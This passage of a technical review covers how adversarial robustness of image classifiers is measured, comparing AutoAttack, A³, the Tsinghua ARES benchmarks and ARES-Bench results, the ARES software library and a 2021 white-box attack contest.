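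The detector caught every BIM and PGD image in the same CIFAR-10 test, so these results don't show a fault peculiar to AutoAttack. All three attacks can use the whole budget, whereas DeepFool and C&W look for the smallest change that works. However, Lorenz and colleagues also tried AutoAttack at smaller budgets and still found it easier to detect than competing attacks.

Lorenz and colleagues also tested only networks without adversarial training, whereas RobustBench exists to rank robust models. In the Tsinghua tests, the median change that BIM needed to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 model was 0.002, or about half a colour step, so a budget of eight steps is about 16 times that. For the adversarially trained PGD-AT model, the median was 0.030, nearly the full budget. DeepFool and C&W would also need large changes to fool a robust model, and would probably lose much of their advantage.

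A detector is also a defense, and an attacker who knows about it can try to evade it. Tramèr and colleagues evaded many detectors by altering an image until the network's internal response to it resembled the response to an ordinary image of another class. None of the attacks that Lorenz and colleagues compared was designed to evade the detector.

Their broader point is more persuasive. Results at a budget of 8/255 on tiny images may not generalize to systems that process large photographs, or to attackers who can't risk visible changes. That is a reason to report several budgets and use larger images, and the same criticism applies equally to the CIFAR-10 half of the Tsinghua benchmark.

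### How much does AutoAttack miss?

A stronger attack would lower AutoAttack's robust accuracy figures, and at least one, A³, does so consistently. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*. (They are not the Liu and Cheng who introduced RSE.) A³ restarts a PGD-like attack many times and includes measures to save computation.

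Before each run, A³ moves the image to push the model's class scores in a certain direction, for example by lowering the score of the true class. The first directions are random. A³ then checks which ones led to successful attacks on that model and uses similar ones more often in later runs. At every restart, it also sorts the remaining images by loss and drops those that are hardest to attack, starting with none and eventually dropping 97%. Dropped images count as robust, so the result is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy.

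On 47 models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, A³ always gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, by about 0.1 points on average and 0.46 points at most. For TRADES, A³ gave 53.01% and AutoAttack gave 53.08%, a difference of seven images in 10,000. A³ needed about a tenth of AutoAttack's forward passes and a fifth of its backward passes, although the reduction was much smaller on several models whose reported robustness had been far too high. A³ also won a 2021 contest that Alibaba and Tsinghua organised and ran on ARES.

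On these results, A³ looks like a good candidate to replace AutoAttack on RobustBench, but the switch would barely change the rankings. Liu and colleagues also ran ordinary PGD for 100 steps, using the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score as the loss. This left TRADES with 54.02% accuracy, within a percentage point of AutoAttack's result. A similar attack would have removed most of the error in the Tsinghua figure for TRADES, but with five times the computation of 20-step BIM.

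The close agreement is reassuring for ordinary adversarially trained models but is weaker evidence for unusual ones, because A³ also depends on gradients and may fail where AutoAttack's main attacks fail. A³ learns good starting points for each model, but it doesn't find and exploit the flaw in a particular defense, so despite its name it is not an adaptive attack in the sense used by Tramèr and colleagues.

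AutoAttack can sometimes succeed without such a search. Another Tsinghua defense, which Pang, Dong and others published in 2020, trains a network to place each image near a fixed centre for its class. Tramèr and colleagues saw that its highest class score tended to be near 0 and the others near −200, which severely weakens attacks that use cross-entropy loss. Dividing the scores by a constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%, so they wrote a new loss that pulls the image directly towards a wrong class's centre, which lowered accuracy to below 0.5%. AutoAttack's DLR loss, which doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, lowered accuracy to 0.00% on the same defense without any customisation.

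AutoAttack does worse on the network by Xiao and colleagues that keeps only the largest values in each layer. It left the network with 18.5% accuracy, but when Croce and Hein ran Square Attack alone with twice as many queries and ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. Tiny changes to the input make this network's output jump, so gradients are of little use. Evaluating a defense like this requires working out why the standard attack struggles and then building a better one.

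### Can language models write adaptive attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate this work. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, later helped test whether language models could do it. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues had a language model agent try to break published defenses without human help.

Their agent broke 75% of the defenses that resembled homework exercises, but only 13% of those with real research code. A stronger language model broke fewer of the exercises (54%) but more of the real defenses (21%). Success on the exercises was therefore a poor guide to success on researchers' own code, which a leaderboard would have to handle.

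These rates date from March 2025 and probably understate what agents can do now, because language models have since become much better at programming. A capable agent could examine every new entry on a leaderboard, including the randomized and gradient-free models that RobustBench excludes. Each successful attack would be easy to confirm by running the altered images through the model. Comparing models would be harder, because an agent might find the flaw in one defense and miss an equally serious flaw in another.

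### Which method answers which question?

| Question | Suitable method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two conventional models is more robust at a standard budget? | AutoAttack, as on RobustBench | Gives no information about other budgets |
| How does robustness change with the size of the perturbation? | Accuracy plotted against budget | Only as good as the attack at each point |
| How many queries would an outsider need? | Score-based and decision-based attacks, plotted against queries | Depends heavily on the attack and its settings, especially for randomized models |
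| Can an attacker use a different model to fool this one? | Transfer tests with several substitutes, including one fitted to the target | A poor substitute makes the target look robust |
| Does a new kind of defense really work? | An adaptive attack | Needs skilled work, and failure to break the defense is not proof |
| How much robustness is certain? | A certificate | Often far below the true value |

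Computing a robustness curve with AutoAttack combines the best features of the first two methods. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), by the Tsinghua group and its partners, kept curves as its criterion, and a curve can be computed with a strong attack. It is simplest to start at the smallest budget and work upwards. An adversarial example within 2/255 is also within 4/255, so only images for which the attack fails at one budget need testing at the next. The curve therefore never rises as the budget grows, and every failure on it corresponds to an adversarial example that the attacker is allowed to use.

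A five-point curve computed with A³ would need fewer forward passes than a single AutoAttack score. In Liu and colleagues' tests, AutoAttack needed 42 million forward passes to evaluate TRADES on CIFAR-10 at one budget, and A³ needed 3.6 million. Running A³ at five budgets would therefore take roughly 18 million, or perhaps 30 million if the attack failed on most images at the smaller budgets.

Such a curve would still describe only white-box attacks, not how many queries a black-box attacker needs or how well attacks transfer. It would also have AutoAttack's problems with randomized models and uninformative gradients. But it could settle at least one open question from 2020. Dong and colleagues found with 20-step attacks that PGD-AT overtakes TRADES at a budget of 0.15, while Croce and Hein tested the two models only at about 0.031. Running AutoAttack on both at 0.15 would show whether the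 reversal is real or whether the weaker attacks were just less effective against PGD-AT than against TRADES.

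## What did the ARES-Bench study of 2023 change?

ARES-Bench, the Tsinghua group's second large benchmark, kept the robustness curve but switched to a much stronger attack, AutoAttack, for the white-box curves. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Chang Liu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues drew these curves using a binary search for each image, as in 2020. The change largely addresses the criticism in the RobustBench paper about missing attacks, and the curves still include budgets that the RobustBench leaderboard does not cover.

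The choice of models also moved closer to RobustBench's. ARES-Bench has no randomized defenses or input transformations such as JPEG compression, and every defended model in it relies on adversarial training. It also has no score-based or decision-based attacks, so it did not retest the doubtful 2020 finding that randomized defenses resist query-based attacks.

### Models and tests

All 55 models classify ImageNet photographs. They use 25 network designs, of which 13 are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. The other 12 are Transformers, which cut the image into patches and use a mechanism called self-attention to relate the patches to one another. The models fall into four groups by training:

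- 24 had normal training on ImageNet.
- Nine were first trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images in about 21,000 classes.
- Three began with self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels.
- 19 had adversarial training.

The group trained 12 of the last 19 models itself, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and took the rest from other researchers. To save computation, it made each training example with only three PGD steps, each two thirds the size of the budget.

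The white-box attacks were FGSM, PGD with 100 steps, and AutoAttack. Testing all 50,000 validation images would have taken too much computation, so the researchers tested a random sample of 1,000.

They also ran five transfer-based attacks at 8/255. Two of these, MIM and DIM, were in the 2020 benchmark, and the other three are later methods that change how the attacker computes gradients on the substitute model. The researchers made adversarial examples on each model in turn and tried them on the others, with normally and adversarially trained models in separate grids. The 2020 benchmark had relied on one main substitute per dataset.

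ConvNext, a convolutional design from 2022, was the best substitute among the normally trained models. Adversarial examples transferred less well between convolutional networks and Transformers than between similar designs. Adversarially trained models that did well against white-box attacks generally did well against transferred examples too.

### Robust accuracy at 4/255

The table shows the percentage of the 1,000 images that some of the adversarially trained models classified correctly at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. S, B and L at the end of a model's name stand for small, base and large.

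| Model | Type | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinL | Transformer | 79.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 |
| ConvNextL | Convolutional | 78.8 | 61.7 | 60.1 |
| SwinB | Transformer | 76.6 | 60.2 | 57.3 |
| ConvNextB | Convolutional | 77.2 | 59.0 | 56.8 |
| SwinS | Transformer | 76.6 | 58.4 | 55.6 |
| ConvNextS | Convolutional | 77.3 | 56.9 | 54.3 |
| ViTB | Transformer | 74.7 | 52.2 | 49.7 |
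| XciTL | Transformer | 75.8 | 57.1 | 49.6 |
| ResNet152 | Convolutional | 72.4 | 49.6 | 46.7 |
| ResNet152-FD | Convolutional | 67.0 | 48.8 | 41.0 |
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 67.0 | 38.7 | 34.1 |

SwinL set a record of 62.3%, well above XciTL, the RobustBench model the researchers used for comparison. SwinL beat ConvNextL by only 22 of the 1,000 images. If the two models' results differed on 150 images, the 95% margin of error on the gap would be about 24 images, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

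The sample of 1,000 images also seems to have been slightly easier than the full validation set, since 17 of the 19 adversarially trained models were more accurate on it, by up to 1.6 points. RobustBench lists the group's Swin-L at 59.56%, nearly three points below the figure here, and the different test images probably explain part of that gap.

A few figures in the preprint are inconsistent. The main results give accuracy under FGSM as 63.2% for SwinB and 55.9% for ViTB, but a later table on training methods gives 73.4% and 69.2%. The lower figures are more believable, because the other Swin and ConvNext models score two to four points higher under FGSM than under PGD, while 73.4% would put SwinB 13 points higher. All five models in that part of the later table have similarly high figures, which suggests that the researchers used a weaker FGSM setting there.

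XciTL's 57.1% under PGD is also suspicious, because it is higher than the model's 55.7% under one-step FGSM. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports 52.1% on the same 1,000 images. Its PGD figures for the two smaller XciT models match ARES-Bench's to within 0.1 points, so 57.1% is almost certainly a misprint. None of these errors affects the AutoAttack column.

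The researchers also ran ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, and SwinL and ConvNextL again came first and second. That budget is tiny for images of this size, allowing a typical change of only a third of a colour step per value. SwinL's accuracy fell by only five points under AutoAttack, so the ℓ2 ranking depends heavily on accuracy without an attack.

### Are Transformers more robust?

The ARES-Bench researchers argued for robustness curves by pointing to two studies from 2021 with conflicting results. Tang and colleagues reported in their RobustART benchmark that Transformers withstand adversarial attacks better than convolutional networks, while Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk found no such advantage. According to the ARES-Bench researchers, the studies disagreed because they used different perturbation budgets, and a curve would have shown both results.

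The researchers' own curves make this explanation plausible. Among normally trained models, SwinB and two other Transformers, XciTL and T2T24, start with high accuracy but lose it quickly as the perturbation budget grows. ViT, the original vision Transformer, starts lower but holds up best against large perturbations. Comparisons at small and large budgets could therefore favour different models. But the researchers did not rerun the two earlier studies at matching budgets, so they have not shown that the budget was the whole cause.

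The choice of models matters at least as much. In the table above, the Transformer SwinB leads the convolutional network ResNet50 by 23 points, but ViTB, also a Transformer, trails the convolutional ConvNextS by almost five. Swin beats ConvNext at all three sizes, but only by 0.5 to 2.2 points.

The researchers conclude that self-attention is not the main cause of robustness, and the close results for Swin and ConvNext support this. They instead credit features that ConvNext shares with Transformers: cutting the image into patches at the first layer, using larger filters, and having fewer activation and normalization layers. This explanation is less certain, because they did not vary these features one at a time and they trained the ResNets differently. ConvNext and the Transformers trained for 300 passes through the data, while the ResNets trained for 95 with a different optimiser. The ResNet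 recipe was not the best available, since an earlier ResNet50 from RobustBench scored 36.9% under AutoAttack, against 34.1% for the group's own.

### The ResNet152 reversal

Two versions of ResNet152 are the study's clearest case of a ranking that depends on the budget. The group trained one at 4/255. The other, ResNet152-FD, is the FD model with denoising layers from the 2020 benchmark. Its training budget was larger, at 16/255 according to the main text or 8/255 according to the appendix.

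The group's model leads ResNet152-FD by 46.7% to 41.0% under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 4/255, but ResNet152-FD is ahead at 8/255. A leaderboard that tested only at 4/255 would therefore give the wrong ranking for anyone who expects attackers to make changes twice as large.

Most of the gap at 4/255 exists before any attack. The group's model starts at 72.4% accuracy and loses 25.7 points by 4/255, while ResNet152-FD starts at 67.0% and loses 26.0. ResNet152-FD overtakes the group's model at larger budgets only because the group's model then falls faster. This fits the suggestion by Risse and colleagues that adversarial training pushes class boundaries just past the training budget and little further. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training budget, because the two models also differ in their layers and in other aspects of their training.

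A curve drawn with PGD would have made the two models look almost equal at a budget of 4/255, where one is clearly better under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. The models are only 0.8 points apart under 100-step PGD, but AutoAttack lowers the score of ResNet152-FD by a further 7.8 points and that of the other model by only 2.9.

This reversal matters more in practice than the one between TRADES and PGD-AT, because both budgets here are in ordinary use.

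It is also an exception within the study. The researchers note that the adversarially trained designs behave consistently across budgets and that the curves of similar designs are nearly parallel. For those models, a single AutoAttack score gives the same ranking as the whole curve. This is partly due to the choice of models, since all the adversarially trained ones except ResNet152-FD had the same training budget of 4/255, according to the appendix.

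A curve is therefore most useful for comparing models that had different training budgets, or normally trained models of different designs. It also helps in deciding whether adversarial training is worthwhile, since a normally trained model is usually more accurate on unperturbed images but becomes less accurate than an adversarially trained one at some small perturbation budget. For two similar networks with the same training budget, computing the full curve adds little except their accuracy at other budgets.

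### What adversarial training costs on ordinary images

ARES-Bench also measures natural robustness, which is accuracy on images that differ from the training data for reasons other than an attack. Three of its ten datasets are close to the original ImageNet test, and the other seven contain larger changes. The table gives ConvNextL's results, in percent, on the standard test and those seven datasets.

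| Dataset | Normal training | Pre-trained on ImageNet-21K | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 84.3 | 86.6 | 78.1 |
| ObjectNet (odd backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints) | 27.1 | 30.6 | 17.7 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that are hard for ResNet50) | 41.3 | 59.8 | 14.1 |
| ImageNet-V (difficult viewpoints) | 22.0 | 27.3 | 12.8 |
| ImageNet-C (noise, blur, weather and digital damage) | 55.4 | 63.7 | 40.7 |
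| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and similar) | 53.5 | 64.2 | 59.4 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (altered textures) | 23.9 | 24.9 | 25.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 40.1 | 49.9 | 45.1 |
| Average of all ten | 51.0 | 57.4 | 44.4 |

The ImageNet-C row shows one minus the model's error rate relative to that of AlexNet, an early deep network, rather than accuracy. The figure is averaged over 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. The researchers also plotted accuracy against severity, which extends the robustness curve to non-adversarial damage.

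Adversarial training made ConvNextL worse at recognising objects from odd angles or in damaged photographs, but better at recognising drawings and altered textures. The researchers attribute this to the model relying less on texture and more on shape. To test this, they filtered fine detail out of images and measured how much detail each model needed to classify them correctly. After adversarial training, the measure fell from 32.1 to 22.8 for ResNet50 and from 28.1 to 21.6 for SwinB, so both models came to rely more on coarse features such as outlines. However, the measure doesn't predict which adversarially trained model is more robust. XciTL has a higher value (25.7) than ResNet50 but is far more robust to attacks.

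The overall effect of adversarial training varies by model design. The ten-dataset average fell from 34.1 to 30.2 for ResNet50 and from 46.7 to 42.0 for SwinB, but rose from 35.8 to 39.1 for ViTB. The researchers suspect that adversarial examples work as extra training data for ViT, which has few built-in assumptions about images and overfits easily. But they took most of the normally trained models from elsewhere, so other differences in training may have contributed. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K helped ViTB much more, raising its average to 51.9.

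In their summary, the researchers call the conflict between natural and adversarial robustness an "inherent tradeoff". ViT is an exception, and the evidence shows only that current adversarial training usually involves this tradeoff.

Bunzel found a larger loss of accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs, where robust models scored 8.5 to 20 points below ordinary models of the same design. The loss depends on the baseline. For ConvNextL, it is 6.2 points compared with the normally trained version and 8.5 compared with the pre-trained one.

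### Which training tricks helped?

Part of the record came from the training recipe. The researchers started with plain adversarial training of SwinS, added common tricks one after another, and measured accuracy at 4/255.

| SwinS training | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 73.9 | 48.7 |
| Plus RandAugment (random changes to the training images) | 74.5 | 49.7 |
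| Plus Mixup (blends of two images and their labels) | 76.4 | 54.9 |
| Plus label smoothing (less than full certainty in the correct label) | 76.9 | 55.4 |
| Plus a running average of the model's weights | 76.6 | 55.6 |

Mixup accounts for 5.2 of the 6.9 points gained. The last two steps together added 0.7 points, or seven images out of 1,000, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers also tried weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small. Adding it after label smoothing lowered robust accuracy to between 53.7% and 54.7%, and the strongest setting did worst. They concluded that the other measures already prevented enough overfitting (fitting the training images too closely).

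Pre-training mostly saved time. SwinB reached 57.4% robust accuracy when starting from ImageNet-21K weights and 57.3% from scratch, but the pre-trained version was already competitive after 100 passes through the training data. Starting ViTB from CLIP's image encoder, which was trained on pictures and their captions, lowered its robust accuracy from 49.7% to 42.8%.

Without the tricks, SwinS scores slightly below XciTL's 49.6%, so the design alone does not explain the group's lead. Results for Swin-B support this. On the same 1,000 images and at the same budget, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports 38.8% for a 2022 Swin-B by Mo and colleagues and 53.1% for a 2024 one by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. The ARES-Bench version scores 57.3%. These three models share a basic design but differ by up to 18.5 points, far more than the gap between Swin and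 ConvNext at any size.

### The record and the leaderboard since 2023

The record lasted about a year. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, from a model with a billion parameters and a training set of more than a billion images. To limit the computation required, the researchers began with a light training stage and followed it with a shorter, more intensive one. The paper reports an improvement of 11.4 points over the previous record, which implies an earlier best of 59.6%, in line with RobustBench's figure for the group's Swin-L.

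A plain ViT set the new record, although that design had ranked below both Swin and ConvNext in ARES-Bench. At a much larger scale, a model could set the record without the features that the Tsinghua group considered most important for robustness.

The 2023 result has held up better on RobustBench, where the group's Swin-L was still a close second in August 2025. Bunzel gives a range of 26% to 64% for the leaderboard's ImageNet models in July 2026, so the 71.0% model was evidently not among them. Of the 30 models in that comparison, 29 used no additional training data, so they are a poor guide to what training on a billion images can achieve.

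The Tsinghua group set up its own ARES-Bench leaderboards on a university website and released the models. It is unclear whether anyone still updates the leaderboards. In March 2026, the front page of the group's public code repository, thu-ml's *ARES 2.0*, mentioned neither the leaderboards nor the 2023 study, and it asked users to cite the 2020 paper. The 1,000 test images are still in use. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, published in November 2026, measured the accuracy of 17 additional classifiers from RobustBench on these images.

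## What can the ARES software do, and is it still maintained?

ARES is a Python library for attacking image models and measuring their accuracy under attack. The Tsinghua group wrote it for the 2020 benchmark and later rewrote it as ARES 2.0. The new version has more attacks and can also test object detectors, but its documentation no longer describes a tool for computing robustness curves. The last known change to the code was in October 2023.

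### Why the group wrote its own software

Several libraries of attacks already existed in 2020, including CleverHans, Foolbox, Advbox and the *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)* from IBM. Dong and colleagues give three reasons why these were not enough. Each library had fewer than 10 of the benchmark's 15 attacks, and most of those were white-box. The libraries had code for a few defenses, but not the trained weights that the defenses' inventors had released. None could compute the two kinds of robustness curve.

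The second reason is the strongest. A researcher can add a missing attack or a curve to an existing library, but retraining someone else's defense can easily produce a weaker copy, as happened with PGD adversarial training in DEEPSEC.

The software was first called RealSafe, which is also the name of a product from RealAI, a company where one of the paper's authors worked. Dong and colleagues' conference slides list 11 attacks and 16 trained models in the first version. It was renamed ARES, short for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Safety, around the end of 2020. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / thu-ml/ares issues and pull requests*, a list apparently from early 2025, includes three proposals from about four years earlier titled "Change repo's name", and a fourth to undo one of them.

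Two unrelated tools share the name ARES. *AI Robustness Evaluation System* (Nedoshivina, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) is IBM's software for attacking language models. *Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a Stony Brook University framework for simulated contests between attackers and defenders.

### How the original version computed a curve

The original software has five parts: datasets, attacks, backbone classifiers, defenses and evaluations. A backbone classifier is an ordinary network that a defense builds on. The JPEG defense, for example, compresses each image and passes it to an undefended network, which is ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10 and Inception v3 for ImageNet. Each part has a standard interface, so researchers can run a new attack on all the existing models without rewriting them.

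To test a new model, users write a short wrapper around it. The tutorial *Defining & Using Models* covers two types of wrapper, one for models that return only a label and one for models that also return the raw class scores. The decision-based attacks work with either type, but all other attacks need the scores. The wrapper must also specify the number of classes, the image size and the range of valid pixel values.

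This version ran on TensorFlow, one of the two main frameworks for programming neural networks, and could also test models written in the other, PyTorch. Anyone wrapping a PyTorch model had to convert the images, because PyTorch stores the colour channels first and TensorFlow usually stores them last. The Boundary and Evolutionary attacks needed separate software to run parallel processes, and an early user reported an error with it.

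The README of this version, thu-ml's *ARES*, includes an example command that produces the data for a whole curve. It runs an untargeted MIM attack under the ℓ∞ norm against an undefended ResNet-56, using the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each image, the program looks for the smallest change that fools the model. It saves the results in mim.npy.

Users draw the curve by counting the values above each budget, as in the earlier ten-image example. The command uses ten iterations, half as many as the white-box tests in the 2020 paper, so a serious evaluation would need more.

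### Running an attack in ARES 2.0

By about 2022, the repository also had a folder with a PyTorch version of ARES. ARES 2.0, a full rewrite that runs on PyTorch, came out by October 2023. thu-ml's *ares.utils package* lists 19 attacks. Eleven are from the 2020 benchmark, covering all of its attacks except ZOO. The other eight include AutoAttack, PGD and several newer transfer-based attacks.

The example in thu-ml's *Attacking Image Classification Models* runs PGD on a model named resnet50_at:

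1. Download the ImageNet validation images and choose a model. ARES 2.0 provides 65 robust models, and users can also load one from timm, a popular collection of image classifiers, or write their own.
2. Set the options in a file called attack_configs.py. For most attacks, these include the norm (ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞), the perturbation budget, the step size, the number of steps, and whether the attack is targeted.
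3. Run the script run_attack.py with the names of the model and the attack, the location of the images and labels, and the image size.

The tutorial doesn't explain how to read the script's output, in which the most important figure is accuracy under attack. If resnet50_at is the adversarially trained ResNet50 from ARES-Bench, as its name suggests, it should classify about 39% of images correctly under PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The exact figure will depend on the number of PGD steps and the choice of images.

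Users can also call an attack directly from Python by giving it a batch of images and their true labels. The attack returns the altered images, and the user then runs the model on them and counts the correct answers.

Anyone who does this should check the default settings in thu-ml's *ares.attack package*. Most attacks with a fixed budget use 4/255, but AutoAttack's default is 0.3, or roughly 76/255. Carlini and colleagues consider most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable at 0.2, so a test at 0.3 says almost nothing about a model. Some defaults for query-based attacks are also far from the settings of the 2020 benchmark:

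| Setting | 2020 benchmark | ARES 2.0 default |
|---|---|---|
| Query limit, NES | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Samples per step, NES | 100 | 10 |
| Test step, NES | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Query limit, NATTACK | 20,000 | 1,000 |

The larger test step should help NES against randomized defenses such as RSE, whose noise masked the differences that a step of 0.001 produced. But the new limit of 1,000 queries allows little averaging to reduce that noise. NATTACK uses 100 queries per round, so it gets only ten rounds, while Li and colleagues used up to 600 rounds, with more queries in each, to break RSE. With these defaults, a model could look much more robust to query-based attacks than it is.

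Robustness curves now require extra code. thu-ml's *Welcome to ARES's documentation!* lists packages for attacks, object detection, defenses, datasets, models and utilities, but not the benchmark package that contained the old command. Most attacks in ARES 2.0 test one budget at a time, so users must write either a loop that runs the attack at several budgets or a binary search for each image, like the one in ARES-Bench.

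C&W and DeepFool still look for the smallest change directly, so users only need to measure the changes in the images they return. However, DeepFool suits only models with a small number of classes, which rules out ImageNet. The loop isn't difficult to write, but it is odd that the group left this feature out, since curves were central to both of its benchmarks.

### Object detection and robust training

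An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. ARES 2.0 can attack detectors from mmdet, a widely used collection, and by default uses the validation images of the COCO 2017 dataset. thu-ml's *Attacking Object Detection Models* covers two kinds of attack. One changes the whole image within a perturbation budget, using FGSM, PGD or one of six related methods. The other puts a patch at the centre of each object, with a pattern found by gradient descent. Objects of the same class share a pattern, and each object can have only one patch.

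The repository also has results for ten detectors, which thu-ml attacked using PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 2 (presumably 2/255). The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a detector for finding objects with accurate boxes and few false alarms. These are six of the ten:

| Detector | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.570 | 0.086 |
| YOLOX | 0.491 | 0.098 |
| Deformable DETR | 0.469 | 0.067 |
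| Faster R-CNN | 0.422 | 0.041 |
| RetinaNet | 0.365 | 0.027 |
| SSD | 0.295 | 0.039 |

All ten detectors fell below 0.10 under PGD. DINO has the best score without an attack and YOLOX the best under PGD, but at such low scores the difference has little practical meaning. The table covers only one attack at one budget, the kind of evaluation the group criticised in 2020. A curve would need to include budgets well below 2/255 to show how quickly each detector fails.

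For adversarial training, the example in thu-ml's *Robust Training for Image Classification* trains a ResNet50 on ImageNet. The user edits a settings file and launches the training on several GPUs. The program can also heavily alter the training images, with options including Mixup, the trick that helped most in ARES-Bench. An earlier folder in the repository, thu-ml's *EasyRobust*, did a similar job for convolutional networks and Transformers.

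### Is anyone still maintaining ARES?

Dong and colleagues promised in 2020 to maintain both the platform and the benchmark. According to the Ecosyste.ms catalogue, the group created the public repository on 19 March 2020, and changes were last uploaded on 15 October 2023. When the catalogue checked in March 2025, the repository had 501 stars (given by users who like or want to follow a project) and 88 forks (copies that other people can modify).

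There is no sign of newer work. The README in thu-ml's repository was the same in March 2026 as a year earlier, though small changes elsewhere in the code are possible. The repository page listed 190 changes and six contributors over the project's lifetime, and no numbered releases. As of March 2025, the group had not formally ended the project by archiving the repository, which would have made it read-only.

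Users' questions and bug reports have also gone unanswered. In the early 2025 list from Ecosyste.ms, the five latest were all open, with no comments. One user asked where to find the weights of newly added models, and another reported that the Boundary attack made no change to the image. In the project's first year, a complaint about a slow test received 14 comments. The 2025 list also included automated proposals to update PyTorch and other packages, which were still waiting for approval.

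The age of ARES's attack code doesn't make it wrong, since algorithms such as PGD haven't changed. Installation is a bigger problem because the instructions require Python 3.10.9 and specific releases of three packages. Those releases are at least three years old and may not work with newer hardware and software. ARES 2.0 also lacks some stronger attacks, such as A³.

### How does it compare with RobustBench and ART?

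RobustBench's library is easier to use for standard tests. Users can install it from PyPI, load a model and compare their result with the leaderboard, whereas ARES users have to download the whole repository and install its dependencies step by step. RobustBench's April 2025 release is also 18 months newer than the last known change to ARES. The RobustBench team still called the leaderboard "actively maintained" in a copy of the README that Ecosyste.ms held in June 2026, although researchers have added few models recently.

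ART is a general security library that covers adversarial examples as well as attacks that tamper with training data, copy a model through its answers, or work out private facts about the training data. Trusted-AI's ART repository had changes as recent as 24 January 2025, 15 months after the last known changes to ARES. OpenTrain, a catalogue of research code, counted 6,028 stars for ART in June 2026, about twelve times as many as ARES had in 2025. Stars measure interest and not quality, but a library with more users is more likely to have someone who finds and fixes its faults.

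RobustBench is the better choice for ranking an ordinary robust classifier, and ART suits teams that also worry about stolen models or tampered data. ARES 2.0 is still worth the effort for researchers who want the ARES-Bench models, or who need transfer-based, query-based and detector attacks in one PyTorch library. They will probably have to fix installation problems themselves.

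## How did Chinese researchers use ARES and build on its methods?

In early 2021, more than 1,600 teams entered a contest that ran on ARES. The Tsinghua group and Alibaba's security department organised it alongside a workshop at CVPR, the computer vision conference where the 2020 benchmark had appeared. *Call for Papers and Participation of challenges with $100K* (Su, 2021) advertised a $100,000 prize pool for this contest and a second one on unrestricted attacks. It also promised the top 20 teams a fast track in Alibaba's campus recruitment.

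### The white-box contest

Each team wrote a white-box attack to fit the standard ARES interface. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition*, describe three stages:

| Stage | Teams | Models | Images from each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All | 15 that teams could inspect | 1,000 |
| Second | Best 100 | 15 secret ones | The same 1,000 |
| Final | Best 20 | The same secret ones | 10,000 |

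In each set of 15 models, 13 classified CIFAR-10 images and two classified ImageNet photographs. The organisers kept the second set secret so that nobody could tailor an attack to a particular defense. They used only adversarially trained models, partly because these always give the same answer for the same image and have usable gradients. RobustBench also requires both properties, so the group had moved towards its entry rules two years before ARES-Bench.

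An attack's score was the percentage of images that a model misclassified after the attack, averaged over the 15 models. This included images that the model got wrong before the attack, so the score differs from the attack success rate defined in the 2020 benchmark. The organisers ranked attacks at one ℓ∞ budget per dataset, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, although the group had argued a year earlier for using full robustness curves.

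An attack could average at most 100 gradient computations and 200 forward passes per image. It also had to finish running against all 15 models within three hours on one graphics processor, which took 100-step PGD a little under two hours. Because the per-image limits were averages, a team could use less computation on easy images and more on difficult ones.

The organisers received over 2,500 submissions, which suggests that many of the teams submitted only once or not at all. They judged about 100 of the attacks to be high quality.

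### How the best attacks worked

The winning team, from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, scored 51.10, and the sixth-place team scored 50.89. The gap was about 330 of the 150,000 model-image pairs in the final.

The scores were close partly because the methods were so similar. Five of the top six teams used or adapted output diversified initialization (ODI), an existing technique for choosing where PGD starts. ODI first takes a few steps of the form

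x ← clip(x + ε · sign(∇ₓ (w · f(x))))

where f(x) is the list of class scores and w is a list of random weights between −1 and 1, one for each class. These steps push the scores in a random direction, and ordinary PGD then starts from the resulting image. With new weights at each restart, the attack can approach different wrong classes.

The fourth-placed team, BorderLine, published scores for several versions of its attack in the first stage:

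| Attack | Score |
|---|---|
| PGD | 46.18 |
| PGD with ODI | 51.76 |
| Plus a different target class at each restart | 52.09 |
| Plus momentum | 52.23 |
| The team's own starting method in place of ODI | 52.40 |

Better starting points raised the score by 5.6 points, while all the later changes together added 0.6. BorderLine's own method replaces ODI's random direction with the class scores of another real image and moves the attacked image's scores towards them.

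Most of the other ideas were ways to save computation. The third-placed team, S3L, found that about half the images were easy to attack and about 40% were almost impossible, so the teams' results differed mainly on the remaining 10% or so. S3L first ran a five-step attack at a larger budget than permitted, such as twice the limit. If that failed, the team assumed that the image was robust at the real budget and dropped it. The team estimated that this assumption was wrong for only about one image in 10,000.

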